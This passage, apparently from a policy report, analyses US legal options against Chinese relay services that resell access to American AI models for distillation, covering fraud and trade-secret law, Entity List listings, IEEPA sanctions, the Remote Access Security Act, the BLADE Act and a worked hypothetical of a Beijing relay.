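To prove wire fraud, prosecutors would have to show that the operator used phone or internet connections in a scheme to get money or property through lies that mattered to the provider. Paying full price is not necessarily a defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause a financial loss. A false name on an Anthropic account might be enough, since Anthropic would not have sold the subscription to the real buyer. The operator could reply that the wire-fraud law protects only money and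 property, and that a model's answers are a service.

Trade-secret charges require a secret that the owner took reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others don't know it. Anthropic sells Claude's ordinary answers to any customer it accepts, so those answers would be hard to call secrets. Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate. But prosecutors would also have to show that the operator knew a laboratory was extracting the reasoning, which would be difficult if the laboratory was one customer among thousands.

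The requests end at American servers, which gives US courts a basis for hearing such cases. Getting the defendant to court is the bigger problem, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Indictments of people in China would probably be hard to enforce whichever law prosecutors choose, according to Just Security. Tremblay, in a law review article on Chinese state-sponsored hacking, notes that computer-fraud and wire-fraud charges face jurisdictional hurdles.

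A provider can also sue. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to resell access to its OpenAI service, and a federal court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. A provider can win such a suit even if the operator never appears in court, but the court can take away only what is within its reach, such as a web address registered through an American company.

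### Listings, sanctions and pressure on suppliers

BIS can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. According to Just Security, the published evidence on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax meets this fairly low standard. BIS might be able to list a large relay that served them on the same grounds, but this would hardly affect the relay, because a listing generally doesn't block access to hosted models and a relay needs few exports.

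Z.AI's case suggests that listing a laboratory doesn't stop it from using US models either. BIS listed the company, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping modernise China's military. Anthropic nevertheless accused it of using fraudulent accounts to reach Claude in 2026.

Financial sanctions are stronger. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block the property of people involved in it. Americans generally may not provide services to anyone whose property is blocked, so answering a sanctioned relay's requests would be illegal even if it wasn't an export. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", but the Treasury has read the exemption as not covering material that doesn't yet exist when someone orders it. A model's answers would therefore seem not to be exempt, though a sanctioned company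 could challenge this in court.

Just Security proposes that the US first add the three laboratories to the Entity List, then issue a new emergency order on the theft of AI capabilities. The order would let the Treasury sanction individual executives, engineers and operators of commercial proxy services without first sanctioning a laboratory. The laboratories would face full sanctions only if they didn't change their conduct. An existing order on cyber-enabled theft might already cover distillation, but Just Security argues that a new one would send a clearer message and allow milder penalties.

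IAPS recommends considering sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which targets trade-secret theft. But Just Security advises against using the act at first, because it is unclear whether extracted answers count as trade secrets.

Officials can also ask payment companies, hosts and code platforms to stop serving relays. Without a legal order, each company can refuse, and Cloudflare declined to act against one relay seller's second web address. Sanctions on a relay operator would require American companies to stop serving it. They would not affect a yuan payment between two people in China, but a US stablecoin issuer could freeze the operator's balance.

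Code platforms are a poor target. GitHub could remove the most common relay programs, but ordinary companies use them to share their own accounts, and thousands of copies already exist.

### The Select Committee's April 2026 report

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the most detailed congressional account of the trade in April 2026. It includes the count of about 11,000 copies of two relay programs. ASIS International wrongly attributed the report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

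The committee found that relays have large customers and their own wholesalers. One operator serves Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading universities, and advertises its service for "model distillation training". Another claims more than 20,000 customers and appears to use accounts tied to US universities. A third supplies credentials to more than 70 smaller relays and handles over $1 million of API usage a day. If the figures for the third are right, part of this scattered market depends on a few suppliers that would be worth finding.

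The committee is less convincing on Chinese telecommunications companies. It concludes that China Telecom and China Unicom, which answer to the Chinese state, can access every prompt and output because the relays' traffic runs over their networks. But encryption between customer and relay normally prevents the two companies from reading the text. The Chinese government could more easily get it from the relay's operator. The two companies also carry much of China's ordinary internet traffic, so using their networks doesn't set relays apart.

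The committee's recommendations on distillation focus more on laboratories than on relays. It wants the State Department to refer suitable cases to prosecutors under economic-espionage and computer-fraud law, and BIS to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. It also wants Congress to define adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, and to fund a centre where AI companies can share information about threats. The committee concedes that some of the conduct it describes "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly".

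The committee's report includes no enforcement case against a relay. Most of its cases concerned smuggled chips, including a March 2026 indictment over $2.5 billion of servers. The software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for exporting chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 1,000 files on the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors in these cases had shipments, an American company or stolen files to work with, but for a relay operator in China they may have only a false name and a record of requests.

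According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about the three laboratories, and sent Beijing a formal message. In the article's assessment, the April measures did not yet impose any consequences. Chinese police, by contrast, detained a relay operator in Shanghai.

### The Remote Access Security Act

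The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS control remote use of an item as well as its export. It defines remote access as access that meets all of these conditions:

- a foreign person gains access to an item under US export jurisdiction;
- the access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
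- the Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

The definition covers negligent access as well as deliberate access, but criminal charges would still require the same proof of intent as now.

Supporters mostly describe the bill as a control on rented chips. Tan explains that BIS can already attach conditions to chips it allows companies to export, but has few ways to restrict the use of chips in American data centres. The bill would cover both exported chips and those in American data centres. BIS's November rule has since restricted many foreign data centres, so the bill would now expand chip controls mainly inside the United States.

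The bill's wording could also cover model queries. A programmer in Shanghai who sends a question to Claude in Virginia is a foreign person using an American computer over a network from another location. BIS could treat either the chips or the model as the item being accessed, and it could write a rule if the Secretary found a serious risk. A provider might object that the programmer can access only Anthropic's service, not the item behind it. The Select Committee, which supports the bill, wants the government to treat remote access to "model capability" like an export, but that phrase doesn't appear in the bill.

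Nothing would change for a provider until BIS used the new power. The bill would let BIS require US providers to check their customers, but it does not itself require those checks. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes the bill as requiring them.

If BIS wrote a rule on model access, export controls would apply to relayed access. A relay operator who gave barred users access to a controlled model could face charges that don't depend on contract or property law. Providers could also face penalties, which would give them a legal as well as a commercial reason to detect relays.

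An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and it was still there in June according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

BIS has no general rule on model access. It could send individual providers letters that take effect immediately, as it did to Anthropic in June. Lawfare notes that a normal rule would involve public comment, which such letters bypass. One weakness of that approach, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, is that BIS has said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it.

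### The 2026 bills against distillation

Two bills deal with relays directly. The House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly provides accounts through which barred users reach a closed US model. The Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, uses almost the same definition. Both exempt services that only disguise a user's location for the sake of free expression, which protects many VPNs.

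| | House bill, as introduced | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the investigation | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Entity List | Agencies vote on whether to add those identified | Commerce must add them within 210 days |
| Sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them or issue a waiver |
| Progress | Left committee by 43 votes to 0, after a session on 22 April | Went to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |

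IAPS reports the House committee vote, and GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act) records the Senate referral. Under the BLADE Act, Commerce would handle the export controls and the Treasury the sanctions, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

Knowingly selling Claude accounts to students in Shanghai would be enough for a relay to meet the definition, even if it had never helped anyone distil a model. The Entity List provisions are narrower and apply only to those who carried out or facilitated an extraction attack. The sanctions provisions also cover account providers that the government has identified, so if Commerce had named a relay under the BLADE Act, the president would have to sanction or exempt it even if it served only students.

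The definition also has gaps. It covers accounts that get around "location restrictions", but Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies in Singapore because of their ownership. A relay operator serving such companies could argue that the definition doesn't apply. The government also only has to investigate relay operators that have a Chinese or Russian connection or carry out extraction themselves. An independent operator in Vietnam who sold to Chinese programmers might fall outside the investigation, and an operator living in California would not count as foreign.

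The timetable is better suited to listing laboratories than relays, many of which last only one to three months. Commerce would have 180 days to investigate and another 30 to make the listings. Under the House bill as introduced, the agencies could vote only on conduct that occurs after the investigation ends. If the investigation takes the full 180 days, they would have only 30 days of such conduct to consider before the deadline.

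Less drastic changes could help providers find relays. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article in Just Security, reports that AI companies hold back from sharing information about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows. Its author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which said competition law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Congress could then protect such sharing by statute. A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

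### A relay in Beijing with servers in Singapore

Suppose an operator in Beijing runs a relay on servers in Singapore, rented from an American hosting company. A merchant has supplied 500 Claude accounts by paying people in Kenya to pass the identity check. The relay's customers are 2,000 programmers and one AI laboratory, all in China, and they pay in yuan.

| Measure | Whom it could reach | Whom it would probably miss |
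|---|---|---|
| Computer-fraud or wire-fraud charges | The merchant, when travelling | The operator, while in China |
| Trade-secret charges | Laboratory staff who extract hidden reasoning, if they travel | The programmers, and an operator who didn't know |
| Entity List | The laboratory, when it buys US chips or software | The relay, which needs few exports |
| Sanctions | The American host and any other US supplier | Yuan payments, and a new relay under another name |
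| Remote Access Security Act, with a BIS rule on models | Anthropic, if it fails to make the required checks | The operator, while in China |
| The bills against distillation | The laboratory, and a relay that stays open long enough | A relay that closes before the government names it |

The people in Kenya may be the easiest for investigators to find, because their names and faces are on the accounts. Charging them would probably not deter the operator.

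Singapore's police could help, as they have with chips. According to the Select Committee, the police raided 22 locations in February 2025 over servers diverted to China, and three people faced charges. In that case, a shell company posed as the servers' final user. But a relay operator who rents servers honestly may not have broken any Singaporean law by violating Anthropic's terms.

Sanctions would work fastest, because the American host would have to cut off the servers once the Treasury named the operator. But a new relay costs only a few hundred dollars to start, and the operator could rent from a host in another country. Sanctioning the wholesaler that supplies 70 relays would do more damage, at least until those relays found other suppliers.

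The laboratory has more to lose than the operator because it may need foreign investors, cloud contracts and customers, and it can't change its name every few months without losing them. But the relay would stay open if the laboratory left, since it would still have 2,000 other customers. A Lawfare article argues that listings, sanctions and prosecutions can't change incentives inside China, where local governments subsidise AI developers.

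### Costs to small firms, allies and Chinese nationals

Companies can face civil penalties under IEEPA even if they didn't know that a customer was under sanctions. A router with three employees would therefore have to screen its customers and find out who owns them, since sanctions also cover companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties. OpenAI can afford a department for this, but a small router may find it cheaper to refuse anyone with a Chinese address or surname. Industry groups have already complained about the burden the House bill could place on cloud companies, and Just Security accepts that the concern is legitimate.

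The bills could also affect allies. They treat any foreigner who extracts a model's abilities as a person or entity of concern, wherever they live, and breaking a provider's ban on training is enough to count as extraction. Suppose a university group in Germany trains a small model on GPT-6 Astra's answers without permission. If Commerce identified the group, the BLADE Act, read literally, would require the president to sanction it or sign a waiver. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the House bill's definition relies too heavily on terms of service. A company could turn permitted research into what the law calls an attack by rewriting its terms, which it can do at any time.

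Controls on remote access would place obligations on data centres in other countries. Tan expects these countries to object to the lost revenue and to American rules applying in their territory, and warns that some data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware, so the companies would have to do most of the checking.

The two bills would treat Chinese nationals outside China differently. The Remote Access Security Act applies to foreign persons, a term that in export law includes a Chinese student in Boston without permanent residence. BIS could write narrower rules, but its June letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner. The BLADE Act counts anyone in the United States as a US person, and nationality alone would not make a Chinese engineer in Toronto a person of concern under that bill.

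### Bargaining the rules away

China can retaliate against new restrictions. Just Security expects it to use its critical mineral exports, because American AI companies have little business in China for Beijing to threaten and the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Washington has suspended the affiliates rule as part of a truce over those exports. The STOP Shells Act, which the Select Committee supports, would write that rule into law and make it harder to suspend.

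The distillation bills take different approaches to this risk. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* prefers the House version because it lets the president choose whether to impose sanctions, and so offer to withhold them if the laboratories stop. Tan similarly argues that the Remote Access Security Act could help American negotiators even if BIS never used it. But laboratories have less reason to fear a threat that Washington might trade away for rare earths. The BLADE Act's mandatory sanctions would be harder to trade away, but the president could still waive them after certifying that this was in the national interest and giving Congress an unclassified report on the reasons.
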